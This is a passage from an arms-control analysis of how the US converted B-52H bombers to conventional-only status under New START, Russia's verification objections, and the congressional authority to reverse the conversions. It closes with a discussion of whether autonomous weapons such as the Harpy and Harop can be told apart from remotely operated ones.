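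The conventional use of these missiles is also old. *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024), a guide to telling the aircraft apart, mentions a January 1991 raid in which seven B-52Gs flew from Louisiana to attack Iraq with conventional ALCMs. So a cruise missile under the wing of a B-52 does not prove that the aircraft is a nuclear bomber.

Commanders also wanted to keep the two kinds of B-52H together. In 2010 Maj. Gen. Donald Alston said Global Strike Command would manage a "mini conventional-only B-52 fleet" beside the dual-role one. Lt. Gen. James Kowalski, who then ran the command, said in 2012 that he would spread the converted aircraft evenly through the force. He did not intend to have a conventional-only squadron because he wanted continuity in training. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported both officers' statements.

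The fleet did not turn out quite that way. The 2024 guide lists every B-52H by serial number, base and unit, which gives this distribution for the active aircraft:

| Base | Nuclear-capable | Conventional-only |
|---|---|---|
| Barksdale, Louisiana | 22 | 25 |
| Minot, North Dakota | 21 | 5 |
| Edwards, California (test aircraft) | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 30 |

All 14 aircraft listed under the 93rd Bomb Squadron, a reserve unit at Barksdale, are conventional-only. Scappatura and Tanter warn that some of their unit assignments may be wrong, but errors are unlikely to explain 14 out of 14. They also say the nuclear missiles available to the B-52 force are stored at Minot. If that is right, 25 of the 30 converted bombers are based where there are no nuclear missiles, which restores some of the separation that New START gave up.

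The uneven split would also have affected inspections, because a team could choose two converted aircraft per visit. With the 2024 distribution, the chance of picking a particular converted bomber is 40 per cent at Minot and 8 per cent at Barksdale. When Barksdale rehearsed an inspection in 2010, its treaty office expected visitors to have 15 minutes for each of three B-52s, according to the base's *New START mock inspection* (2010). If the same limit applied to converted aircraft, inspectors needed to know exactly where to look.

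### The declared steps

The best public description of the conversion comes from Russia. In December 2018 the Russian government sent Washington a letter about problems with the treaty, and the Wall Street Journal published it the next month. The War Zone's *What It Will Take To Make The Entire B-52 Fleet Nuclear-Capable* quotes the steps that, according to the letter, the United States had declared in 2015. The letter names the parts without explaining them, but the names indicate roughly what they do:

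1. Crews removed the nuclear code enabling switch and the interconnection box. The switch is presumably the control that lets the crew unlock the weapons once they have the right code. The box is presumably a junction where the wiring from the switch meets the wiring to the weapons.
2. They fitted an inhibitor plate where the switch had been, so that nobody could simply install another one.
3. They removed the cable connectors through which a nuclear weapon exchanges signals with the aircraft.
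4. They capped the wire bundles, closing off the loose ends.

Russia had an interest in making the work sound minor, but according to The War Zone, the list matches what outside experts expected. The translation in Scappatura and Tanter differs slightly, listing an inhibitor for the box as well as the switch, so there may have been two plates.

The steps interrupt the same electrical path in several places. A nuclear missile would still fit on the pylon or the launcher in the bay, and the aircraft could take off with it, but the crew could not unlock it. The Air Force did something similar inside the B-1B's bays. The one difference seems to be that crews cut out the B-1B's wire bundles, according to Master Sgt. Hudson, but capped those on the B-52H. Mark Gunzinger, the former B-52 pilot, thought the necessary wiring was "probably still in place".

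The arms control analyst Pavel Podvig, whom Scappatura and Tanter quote, guessed in 2018 that the conversion largely consisted of removing the socket that connects a weapon's arming mechanism to the equipment in the aircraft. An inspector can check that the socket is gone, but it is harder to check that the equipment it connected to is gone too, because a large aircraft has many places where that equipment could be.

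The location of the parts is uncertain. Scappatura and Tanter discuss them as equipment in the weapons bay, but a switch that the crew operates would presumably be in the crew compartment. Inspectors would then have had to visit both.

### A fin, an antenna or a box

Published accounts differ on the external sign that distinguished converted bombers from nuclear ones. Before the work began, Lt. Gen. Stephen Wilson, then head of Global Strike Command, said the sign was "basically going to be a box", visible from outside, that would show which bombers the Air Force had modified. His remark, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, implies that the converted aircraft would carry the box.

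Later accounts reverse this. According to the 2024 guide, nuclear-capable B-52Hs have a small fin on each side of the rear fuselage, and conventional-only ones do not. The fins are horizontal triangles about 30 cm long, each on a blister several metres forward of the tail. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists named them "New START fins". The War Zone reports that the converted aircraft lack a pair of antennas in the same place. These are probably the same objects, since Scappatura and Tanter report that the fins are dead antennas from older jamming equipment.

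The later accounts are right about which aircraft carry the fins. The Air Force publicly identified the first bomber it converted, and a photograph that Kristensen posted in September 2022 shows that aircraft without fins. Scappatura and Tanter also sorted the active fleet by fins and found 46 aircraft with them and 30 without, exactly the numbers the US government had declared. The fins would be very unlikely to divide the fleet this way if they were unrelated to the conversion.

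Kristensen said his reading came from Air Force officials, who had explained it to him several times. He knew of no public document that stated it outright. He also said that crews moved the fins to the lower fuselage when they converted an aircraft. Wilson's "box" may have been this lower fitting, or an early design that the Air Force dropped.

The fins are disused jamming antennas, and removing them does not stop the aircraft from launching a missile. They only identify the aircraft, so Scappatura and Tanter call them a "non-FROD". In SALT II's terms they are an externally observable difference, like the fairings on the B-52G. Crews had to add those fairings to the bombers that counted under the treaty, whereas the B-52H fleet apparently had the antennas already. The Air Force could therefore leave its nuclear bombers unchanged and alter only the aircraft that were being converted anyway.

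Removing the fins was cheap, but it made a converted bomber recognisable by something it lacked. Anyone who secretly restored a bomber's nuclear capability could leave the fins off, and it would still look conventional. A Russian inspector could check for the fins to see which aircraft the United States had declared as converted, but had to go inside for evidence that the declaration was true.

The two sides had agreed to use bombers' existing serial numbers as unique identifiers in the treaty's shared database, so Russia could already look up an aircraft's declared status by its number. The fins were useful mainly when an observer could see the rear fuselage but could not read the number. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the outward sign was meant to make Russia's monitoring easier.

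### From 34 aircraft to 41

The Air Force took about five years after the treaty's signing to convert its first B-52H. In September 2011, Maj. Gen. William Chambers, who worked on nuclear matters at Air Force headquarters, expected to convert about 34 aircraft, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. That figure follows from the U.S. plan at the time to keep up to 60 deployable nuclear bombers. Twenty of those were B-2s, which left 40 places for a fleet of 74 B-52s. A few months later, Kowalski estimated "roughly 28".

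Chambers also said that the method "has to be approved by both parties to the treaty" and that the Russians would see it soon. Under the American government's analysis of New START, Russia had no such veto. Kehler had said that American compliance experts would approve the plan and that Russia would then see the result at an exhibition. His version is closer to the treaty, but Chambers's remark suggests that at least part of the Air Force expected to need Russian agreement.

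In April 2014 the government decided to keep 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs, four of them test aircraft or otherwise not deployed. It would convert 30 active bombers and 12 in storage.

Mechanics at Barksdale finished converting the first B-52H in the summer of 2015. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* gives the aircraft's serial number as 61-1021, but no B-52H has that number. Scappatura and Tanter list it as 61-0021. The number painted on its nose is 1021, so the serial number in the press release is probably a mix of the two.

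The aircraft belonged to the 307th Bomb Wing, a reserve unit whose own mechanics did the work. So a B-52H could change category at its home base, without the trip to a depot that was supposed to reveal such a change in a B-1B.

The United States exhibited a converted aircraft to Russian inspectors on 10 September 2015, according to the Russian letter. The inspectors said they could not confirm the result. The Air Force continued converting aircraft, at a little over two a month, and had finished by 1 March 2017, 11 months before the treaty's limits took effect.

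The Air Force had planned 42 conversions and completed 41. One active B-52H, 60-0047, burned after an aborted take-off on Guam in May 2016. Scappatura and Tanter presume that this is why only 29 of the 30 active aircraft went through the process. The number of converted aircraft in each group then changed again:

| | Active | In storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned in 2014 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
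| Converted by March 2017 | 29 | 12 | 41 |
| Converted aircraft in 2024 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Two stored aircraft account for the last row. In 2021 the Air Force returned one, 60-0034, to service as a conventional bomber, which brought the active group to 30. It partly dismantled the other, 61-0009, to give engineers a model for trying out new equipment.

In their 2026 article, Scappatura and Tanter instead write that the 41st converted aircraft was lost in an accident. Their earlier guide is more convincing. Its list of destroyed B-52Hs has no entry after the Guam fire, and its tables do not include that aircraft among the 41.

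The fire and the 29 conversions would have left 45 nuclear-capable bombers. The final number was 46 because the Air Force returned 61-0007 to service from desert storage in September 2016 and never converted it.

### Reading the fins in photographs

Scappatura and Tanter made their list to help countries that host American bombers. The United States neither confirms nor denies that a particular aircraft has nuclear weapons on board. Australia, which is preparing to host up to six B-52Hs at a time at its Tindal air base, has declined to say whether they will be nuclear-capable. Outsiders can tell from the fins whether a B-52H is nuclear-capable.

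The two authors searched photographs that aircraft enthusiasts and government press offices had put online for other reasons. To earn a "high" confidence rating, a picture had to meet four conditions:

1. It clearly shows the place on the rear fuselage where the fin would be.
2. It dates from after 5 February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect.
3. The date comes from an official source or from data that the camera stored in the file.
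4. The number on the tail or nose is legible.

A picture taken between March 2017 and February 2018 was rated only "moderate", because the only evidence at that time that all the conversions were complete was an American statement. Earlier pictures received no weight, since the Air Force might have converted an aircraft after it was photographed.

They rated 75 of the 76 active bombers "high". The exception is 60-0018, which they rated "low" because they could not verify the date of a November 2022 photograph that clearly shows its fin, and they found no second picture. For aircraft in storage, they simply accepted the American declarations.

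These ratings measure only how sure the authors are that a given aircraft had fins on a given date. No photograph of the outside can establish that an aircraft without fins is unable to use nuclear weapons. An aircraft's declared status is also inferred from its fins, although the matching totals make the inference a strong one. A list that the aviation writer Jon Lake published in 2022 at first disagreed with theirs on a considerable number of aircraft. The three resolved the differences in discussion, so Lake's agreement is not a fully independent check.

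Kristensen used the method to correct a March 2023 report by a Voice of America correspondent that a "nuclear-capable B-52" had exercised with South Korea. He saw in the South Korean defence ministry's video that the aircraft was 60-0025 and had no fins, and pointed out that it was a converted bomber. The United States had sent a weaker nuclear signal than the report suggested.

In October 2025, the US Air Force released photographs of a B-52H refuelling over the Caribbean during operations near Venezuela, and an account on X noticed that the aircraft had fins. Army Recognition called this the first verified presence of a nuclear-capable B-52H in the region that year. It also overstated two points, writing that New START required the fins and that they mark aircraft certified for nuclear cruise missiles. The treaty required a distinguishing feature but let the owner choose it, and the fins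 show how the United States declared the aircraft, not whether its certification was current or what it was carrying.

Scappatura and Tanter worried that the Air Force might paint over the numbers on its bombers, as its transport command had begun to do on its own aircraft by 2023. Their list would then be much less useful, because nobody could match a new photograph to an entry. An observer with a clear view of the rear fuselage could still tell from the fins whether a bomber had been converted.

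### The trainer that cannot fly

Two years before the first conversion, mechanics at Barksdale used a much cruder method on another B-52H, aircraft 60-0016. It was a ground trainer, on which crews practise maintenance, and New START required the Air Force to make such an aircraft inoperable. McCasland reports in *First B-52H becomes New START compliant ground trainer* that the mechanics cut a piece out of the lugs that hold the vertical tail fin to the fuselage. With the lugs cut, Tech. Sgt. Eric Mabry said, "we will never be able to mount another fin to the plane".

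This trainer was the first B-52H that the Air Force modified to be no longer subject to inspection, and the Air Force planned to modify the trainer at Minot in the same way. Both bases could keep using their trainers to run engines, practise loading weapons and try out upgrades. Removing the tail fin left the nuclear wiring in place, but an aircraft without a tail fin cannot deliver any weapon. An inspector can see the missing fin from across an airfield and needs no knowledge of electronics to understand its effect.

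Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force planned to cut the entire tail section off its retired B-52Gs. The Air Force could not ground the 30 active B-52Hs to keep them from delivering nuclear missiles, because they still had to fly conventional missions.

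## Russia's objection and the return of converted B-52Hs to nuclear use

Russia maintained that it could not confirm that the 41 converted B-52Hs were unable to use nuclear weapons. The United States replied that New START did not require a conversion to be permanent, and the two governments had apparently not settled the matter when inspections stopped in 2020. In 2024 the US Air Force estimated that it could restore about 30 of the bombers for $4.5 million, and Congress permitted it to do so once the treaty expired.

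### Russia's case

Russia made its complaint public on 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect. Its Foreign Ministry announced that Russia had met the limits and took note of the United States' announcement that it had too. But the ministry objected that the United States had done so partly by converting B-52Hs, and launch tubes for the Trident II submarine missile, in a way that left Russia unable to "confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of nuclear use. Pavel Podvig quotes the statement on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. A later statement put the numbers at 41 bombers and 56 launch tubes.

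The ministry's tone was mild at first. Interfax's *Moscow calls for dialogue with Washington on strategic offensive weapons* presented the February statement as a request for talks. By April, Vladimir Ermakov, head of the ministry's arms control department, was saying that Russia would discuss extending the treaty only when the United States fully complied with it again. The ministry also accused the United States of "incorrect manipulations", according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. In October, the ministry responded to new American totals that were supposed to show compliance by saying "We cannot verify that", TASS (2018) reported.

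In a passage of its December 2018 letter quoted by The War Zone, Russia said its inspectors at the September 2015 exhibition "were unable to verify" that the American procedures made the bomber incapable of employing nuclear weapons, as the treaty required. Russia doubted that the steps the Air Force had declared were enough, but did not accuse it there of skipping any. An inspector can see a plate where the code switch used to be, but the plate does not prove that the crew has no other way to send the signal. Scappatura and Tanter think the complaint was about something like this, because the inspectors could not test whether certain electronic equipment in the weapons bay still worked.

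In February 2019, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that the United States had stonewalled repeated requests for a verifiable way to rule out returning the weapons to nuclear use, according to MPR News' *Russian official another nuclear pact with U.S. in trouble* (2019). This request goes well beyond the letter of the treaty, because whether a bomber is incapable of employing nuclear weapons depends on its present condition, while Ryabkov wanted a guarantee about its future.

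### What the 41 bombers did to the totals

The United States had no room to spare under one of the treaty's three limits. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, gives the totals that the State Department announced in February 2018. The last row of this table adds the disputed bombers back:

| | Deployed missiles and bombers | Launchers and bombers, including non-deployed | Deployed warheads |
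|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limit | 700 | 800 | 1,550 |
| Declared US total | 652 | 800 | 1,350 |
| With the 41 B-52Hs | up to 693 | 841 | up to 1,391 |

If Russia was right about the bombers, the United States was 41 over the limit of 800 launchers and bombers but within the other two limits. Counting the 56 launch tubes as well would have put it 97 over. Russia declared 779, which was 21 below the limit.

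Ryabkov said that, in the worst case, the converted weapons could carry 1,286 warheads, which would have nearly doubled the 1,550 that the treaty allowed. Counting 20 cruise missiles on each of 41 bombers gives 820. Counting eight warheads for each launch tube, the number START I assigned to a Trident II missile, adds 448. The total is 1,268, so Ryabkov may have reversed two digits or used slightly different assumptions.

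The comparison with the 1,550 limit mixes two ways of counting. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so the converted B-52Hs would have counted as 41 warheads at most, although they could have carried several hundred if the Air Force had enough missiles.

### What the treaty required

The United States replied that New START did not explicitly require a conversion to be irreversible. While the treaty was in force, Russia could use its inspections to check that the converted weapons were still incapable of nuclear use. Podvig describes this reply in his account of the launch tubes, but it applies equally well to the bombers.

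The treaty's wording supports the US position that a conversion need not be permanent. The protocol allowed a party to convert a bomber by "rendering" it incapable of employing nuclear armaments, after which the bomber would "cease to be subject to the aggregate numbers". The clause does not require the change to be permanent. START I had banned the reconversion of non-nuclear bombers, so the New START negotiators could have copied that ban. In its commentary on New START, the US government also assumed that an owner could reconvert a bomber after giving notice.

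Russia's argument is stronger on confirmation. The owner had to carry out a conversion so that the other side "can confirm the results", and Podvig thinks this was clearly meant to require Russia's agreement that the procedure worked. If the procedures were ambiguous or did not achieve their purpose, the owner had to hold a demonstration, but the treaty did not require the demonstration to be convincing. The United States could therefore satisfy this clause by showing Russia a converted bomber, as it did in 2015, even if the demonstration did not resolve the Russian inspectors' doubts.

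Podvig's reading of the clause would have given Russia a veto over conversions, a problem he acknowledged. He told a reader of his site that Russia could always complain if it wanted to, and that New START had no standard other than the other side's confirmation.

If it was enough that a competent inspector could check the result, the question is a technical one about switches and connectors. The public description of the work favours the United States, because a crew would have needed several missing parts to unlock a missile. However, the Russian inspectors had seen a converted aircraft up close, while outsiders have only the list of steps.

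### Podvig's correction

Podvig first concluded in April 2018 that "Russia probably has a point here". His main example was the launch tubes. As he understood it, the US Navy had removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut, and a crew could reverse both steps. He suggested pouring concrete into the tubes or something similar. Until that was done, he thought it would be more appropriate to count them as non-deployed launchers. Applying the same reasoning to the bombers gives the total of 841 in the table.

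On 18 April Podvig added a correction. A reader had pointed him to a part of the protocol that lists procedures for converting launch tubes and allows the owner to use "any of" them. Concrete was one option, and removing the gas generators was another. Podvig wrote that Russia's point was perhaps "not as strong as I thought", although he still thought Russia had one.

The correction supports the American case less strongly for bombers than for launch tubes. For the tubes, the United States could show that it had followed a listed procedure. The options for bombers were looser, so following them did not settle whether the conversion had made the B-52H incapable of employing nuclear weapons.

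Podvig did not have the details of the B-52H conversion and only guessed that it was reversible. The bombers worried him less than the tubes, because both sides understood that a bomber conversion is "never truly irreversible" and there were arguably other ways to tell that a bomber had a conventional role. He did not list these, but crew training and the location of the nuclear missiles are plausible examples.

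He also said that, as he understood it, New START did not prescribe specific conversion and elimination procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of those in START I. If so, Russia had helped create the problem it was now complaining about. The flexible rules also benefited the United States by letting it convert bombers cheaply without giving up any conventional capability.

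### Attempts at a settlement

In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement in which they would have "agreed to disagree", according to Podvig. It would have outlined their differences without requiring changes to any aircraft. Podvig wrote that "something didn't work out" but did not say what. The statement would have let Russia keep its objection on record and the United States keep its count.

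The War Zone could not establish what more, if anything, the United States did to the bombers in response to Russia's complaints. Ryabkov's accusation of stonewalling suggests that Russia was not satisfied with the answer.

In February 2021 Russia nevertheless agreed to extend New START by five years. Three years earlier, Ermakov had ruled out discussing an extension until the United States changed its behaviour. Neither side is known to have given way on the B-52H in the meantime, so Russia probably decided that keeping the treaty was more important than winning the dispute.

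By then nobody had inspected a bomber for almost a year. This weakened the American reply, which relied on Russia being able to return and check that the bombers were still converted. The two countries had carried out 252 inspections between 2011 and February 2018, but none after the spring of 2020. There is no evidence that the United States restored any of the aircraft during the gap, but Russia would have had trouble finding out if it had.

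Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) cites the "unsatisfactory state of affairs" in how certain parts of the treaty were working as part of the background. Scappatura and Tanter note that the suspension followed almost five years of Russian dissatisfaction with the checks on converted bombers. The War Zone attributes it mainly to American military aid to Ukraine. That explanation seems better, because Russia was willing to extend the treaty in 2021 while the bomber dispute was still unresolved.

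### Section 1626

With New START due to expire in February 2026, members of Congress began preparing to undo the B-52H conversions. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–36*, Texas congressman August Pfluger (2024) proposed that the Secretary of the Air Force "may use" certain funds for the work. The amendment's first sentence reads like an option, but the proposal would make the work mandatory, since the Secretary "shall commence" it within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and must ensure that it is complete by the end of 2029.

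Section 1626 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, allows the Air Force to return converted B-52Hs to nuclear use but does not require it to. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2024) describes the provision as "permissive rather than directive". Liang's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion* (2025) reports that the Senate committee had wanted to direct the Air Force to begin the work, but the compromise left the decision to the executive branch.

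Scappatura and Tanter quote two dates from section 1626, which match those in Pfluger's proposal:

- The process of making the bombers available for nuclear certification is to start no later than 30 days after New START expires. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, so the date was 7 March 2026.
- The reconversions are to be complete by 31 December 2029.

They read these dates as applying only if the administration decides to use its authority. The summary at the top of their article calls the reconversion "Congressionally-mandated", but the article explains that it is discretionary. They presume that section 1626 is still in force because it has no expiry clause and Congress has not repealed it. It is less clear whether the Air Force could still begin after letting the start date pass. The quoted wording does not rule out a bar on starting late, though a missed deadline would be a strange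 reason to forbid an optional programme.

The section also does not distinguish between active and stored aircraft, so the Air Force could claim authority to restore the ten converted bombers stored in the desert as well as the 30 in service.

The same act restricted the notifications and data that the United States could give Russia under New START. Liang reports that Congress allowed disclosures if they were in the national interest or if Russia resumed its own notifications. After the treaty expired, the United States no longer had to notify Russia of a reconversion.

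### What $4.5 million would buy

The Air Force estimated that restoring the nuclear role of about 30 B-52s would cost $4.5 million, or about $150,000 each (Albon, 2024). "We know how to do it and it's relatively easy," said Brian Knight, a manager in the B-52 programme office. Liang puts funding for B-52 upgrades in fiscal year 2025 at $1.2 billion, so restoring the nuclear role of these bombers would have cost less than 0.4 per cent of that year's upgrade funding.

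Knight thought crews could do the work during planned depot maintenance. Brig. Gen. Erik Quigley, who oversaw the bomber programmes, said this would take some planning because the Air Force usually sets the depot schedule two years in advance. Time would not have been a serious obstacle. To meet the 2029 deadline from a start in March 2026, the Air Force would have had to restore about two aircraft every three months, about a third of the rate at which it had originally converted them.

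Knight would not go into the details of the work, and Albon's report does not break the figure down. It is probably the price of parts and labour on the aircraft. A bomber that can carry nuclear weapons needs a good deal more than that:

- The Air Force has to certify the aircraft and keep it certified.
- Crews from conventional-only units have to train for nuclear missions, which in the reserve squadron at Barksdale would mean nearly everyone.
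- The missiles need guarded storage within reach of the bombers, and most of the converted aircraft are at a base that has none of these missiles.
- If the extra bombers are to add to the number of nuclear weapons the force can launch, the Air Force has to buy more missiles and the Department of Energy has to supply the warheads.

This may explain why Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that the restoration "would cost a great deal of money". Smith may have been thinking of the whole programme, while the Air Force's figure probably covered only the work on the aircraft. He also said that the Department of Defense was not interested, and worried that the work would interfere with the upgrades meant to keep the B-52 flying into the 2050s.

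Liang applies the same $4.5 million to 40 bombers, apparently adding the ten in storage to the 30 in service. The figure of 30 is more likely to be right, because it comes from the Air Force and because a bomber needs far more than $112,500 of work, the amount per aircraft if there were 40, to fly again after years in the desert. Liang also treats the money as part of the final act. An authorisation act sets a ceiling on spending, and Congress provides the money in separate appropriations, so including the sum in the act is not evidence that the Air Force has spent any of it.

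### What a low price can and cannot prove

The estimate supports Russia's claim that the United States could easily undo the conversion. An Air Force official called the work easy, and it would cost very little for an aircraft that can carry 20 nuclear missiles. The American officials who told Russia that the converted bombers were incapable of nuclear use had probably known for years that restoring them would be simple.

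The United States did not necessarily break the treaty by making a conversion that could be reversed. Without its code switch and weapon connectors, a B-52H could have been incapable of employing nuclear weapons every day from 2015 to 2026, even if those parts were easy to replace. The treaty did not require a more permanent change.

This argument must have some limit. If a crew could have restored a bomber in ten minutes by plugging in a cable, hardly anyone would have accepted that it was incapable of nuclear use. New START did not specify how long restoration had to take, and the Air Force's estimate does not help much, since $150,000 could pay for a few days of work or several weeks. The Air Force's preference for the depot is not strong evidence that restoration was difficult, because Reserve mechanics had converted the first B-52H at their home base and mechanics there could probably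 have put the parts back.

The time needed for restoration matters because inspections were much better at detecting a long-running violation than at warning of a restoration that took a few days at the start of a crisis. The American reply therefore addressed the fear of long-term cheating well but did little to address the fear of breakout. Breakout is also easier when restoration is inexpensive.

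### From 46 nuclear bombers to 76

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* lists 46 nuclear-capable B-52Hs, citing a 2022 State Department fact sheet. Restoring nuclear capability to the 30 active conventional-only aircraft would bring the total to 76, the whole active fleet. Restoring the ten in storage as well could raise it to 86.

*U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate that approximately 42 B-52Hs are certified for nuclear roles, four fewer than the government's 46. The difference is probably the test and other non-deployed aircraft that the government included. The fleet may also have shrunk to 75. *Air Force will resume B-52 radar testing with second bomber* (Novelly, 2026) reported that in July 2026, after a deadly crash, the Air Force decided to resume tests of the B-52's new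 radar with a second bomber.

With 20 missiles each, 46 bombers can carry 920 nuclear cruise missiles and 76 can carry 1,520. But Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate of only about 500 such missiles for the whole B-52 force. The 46 existing nuclear bombers can already carry all of these, so converting 30 more would not add any weapons in the short term.

Returning the converted B-52Hs to nuclear use would let the Air Force spread its missiles across more aircraft. With 500 missiles, each bomber would carry about 11 in a fleet of 46, but only six or seven in a fleet of 76. An enemy would then have to destroy more bombers to eliminate the same number of missiles, and the Air Force could keep more aircraft in maintenance without losing nuclear capacity. These advantages are real, but smaller than one might expect from the increase in total capacity from 920 to 1,520 missiles.

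The new Long Range Stand-Off missile could change this. It is due to replace the AGM-86B, currently the only nuclear weapon authorised for the B-52, and the Air Force plans to buy 1,087, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some will go to tests and to the B-21. Pfluger also wanted a report on the cost of buying a third more, which would bring the total to about 1,450, close to the capacity of a fully nuclear B-52 fleet. The missiles would cost far more than the wiring. Congress authorised about $834 million for the new missile in fiscal year 2025 alone, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

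### Since the treaty expired

In June 2025 Gen. Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, said the command was ready to provide more nuclear capacity if ordered. A spokesperson for the command said putting more nuclear weapons on the B-52s would also depend on funding, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*.

The command took the same position after New START lapsed, telling The War Zone that it could convert the entire B-52 fleet to carry both kinds of weapon "if directed by the President" (*USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*). At that point the government had not laid out specific plans to enlarge the arsenal. In June 2026 the Arms Control Association still described recertifying the whole fleet as something Congress had permitted, and its figure of about 42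 certified bombers does not indicate an increase.

Neither source rules out that the work has started. The command told The War Zone that it would not comment on the "posturing" of its forces, and the first aircraft could go through the depot without an announcement. The fins on the rear fuselage identified the nuclear bombers because New START required the United States to keep the two groups distinguishable. That obligation has ended, so the fins are now less useful to outsiders as evidence, since the Air Force can restore the electrical parts inside a B-52H and leave the fins off.

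## Whether autonomous weapons look different from remotely operated ones

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A remotely operated weapon is also uncrewed, but a person chooses its targets over a communication link. The two can have the same airframe, sensors, radio and warhead, and sometimes they differ only in their software or in a setting the operator selects.

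A treaty that restricted autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated ones would need a way to tell them apart. The equivalent of SALT II's FROD would be a visible feature indicating that a weapon cannot attack unless a person picks the target. The places to look for such a feature are the cockpit or operator's station, the radio link, the sensors, the onboard computer and the circuit that releases the weapon.

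### The cockpit and the operator's station

A missing cockpit shows only that an aircraft is uncrewed, which is also true of remotely operated drones. An occupied cockpit is not good evidence of human control either.

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for flight tests. In early December 2022, developers uploaded AI software to it and flew it several times over several days, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. In less than a year, the teams were flying the AI in dogfights against a human pilot. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, the U.S. Air Force reported. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, planned to ride along and watch the AI in simulated combat. An observer who saw Kendall in the cockpit could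 easily have assumed that a human was flying.

The Air Force had already equipped the X-62A to fly under the control of experimental software, whereas an ordinary fighter would need some alteration first. But DARPA and the Air Force have since automated the flight controls and sensors of a standard F-16 "without changing the jet's core software", according to Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, a DARPA programme manager. An inspector who knew what to look for might find the added equipment, but it would be weak evidence of autonomy, since crewed fighters also have autopilots and flight-control computers.

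The operator's station is no more reliable as a sign. GA-ASI (2026), the aircraft division of the American company General Atomics, describes a test of its uncrewed jet, the YFQ-42A, in which an operator switched on the autonomy mode from the ground console. A person on the ground then sent the aircraft commands for more than four hours. The autonomous mode therefore needed the console too.

A control station can also be very small. In a 2025 demonstration, the pilot of an F-22 fighter commanded another General Atomics drone, the MQ-20, from a tablet in the cockpit. A satellite that might photograph a control van beside a runway could not photograph that tablet, so when no station is visible, the operator may just be somewhere else.

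### The radio link

A remotely operated weapon needs a link to its operator, but the link need not be by radio. Some attack drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. If inspectors could establish that a weapon had no link of any kind, they could rule out remote operation, but they would not have shown that the weapon was autonomous. The nuclear cruise missiles on the B-52H, for example, fly to targets that people chose before launch.

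The presence of a link is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that a person can communicate with the weapon. That person might choose every target, approve targets the weapon selects, or only call off attacks. An autonomous weapon may also use a link to send back sensor data or receive a new task. An owner could therefore pass off an autonomous weapon as a remotely operated one by leaving its antenna in place.

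An observer might learn more from the radio traffic than from the antenna. A steady stream of video, followed by a command just before each attack, would suggest that an operator was involved. If the traffic was encrypted, though, the observer would have trouble telling whether the operator had chosen the target or only approved it. Silence would also be ambiguous, because crews may avoid transmitting to keep the enemy from locating them.

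### Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy

Target-seeking sensors look more promising, because they differ between the autonomous design and the remotely operated one in a well-known pair of weapons, the Harpy and the Harop. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes both of these loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

The Harpy has an anti-radiation seeker, a receiver that homes in on radar signals. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for, identifies and destroys enemy radars. IAI claims more than 40 years of field experience with it, so autonomous weapons in this sense are not new.

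In the Harop, IAI replaced the Harpy's anti-radiation sensor with a camera for visible and infrared light, and its autonomous guidance with a human in the loop, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). FlightGlobal reported that the operator selects targets over a satellite link while the munition circles. The Harop is also bigger than the Harpy.

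An inspector could tell these two apart, and the difference between their sensors is somewhat related to the operator's role. A radar gives off a signal that a fairly simple receiver can compare with known types. For a long time, only a person could reliably interpret a camera's picture, so the Harop's camera was a reasonable sign that someone was watching.

But that sign depended on the limits of image-recognition software, and a weapon with a camera can still be autonomous. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes a munition that uses its camera to find and identify targets in a designated area "without prior intelligence", plan a route and attack from any direction. The brochure also describes a remote human supervisor who can abort the attack, and lists "man-in-the-loop attack" as a feature.

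These descriptions leave the operator's exact role unclear. The Harop is remotely operated if it waits for the operator to pick a target, but autonomous under the definition used here if it attacks unless the operator aborts. Its camera would look the same in both cases.

The smaller Mini Harpy, which weighs 50 kg, removes the difference because it has both kinds of sensor. IAI's *Mini HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement" of stationary and moving targets, and a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage. On its website, IAI offers human control "or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". It is unclear whether the customer chooses when buying the weapon or the operator chooses when using it. Even if IAI sells two versions, they could differ only in software.

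A remotely operated weapon could also carry either sensor. Its operator needs a camera to see the target, and might want an anti-radiation seeker to help find a radar before deciding whether to attack it.

Tests on the X-62A in April 2026 show the same overlap on a larger aircraft. The Air Force's Kohler reports that AI agents used live data from an infrared pod, which detects other aircraft by their heat, to steer the jet toward an airborne target. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod, says it was an operational sensor and that the AI used it for 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. A human fighter pilot can use the same kind of pod, so finding one on an aircraft does not show whether a person or a program is using the data.

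### Air defences with an automatic mode

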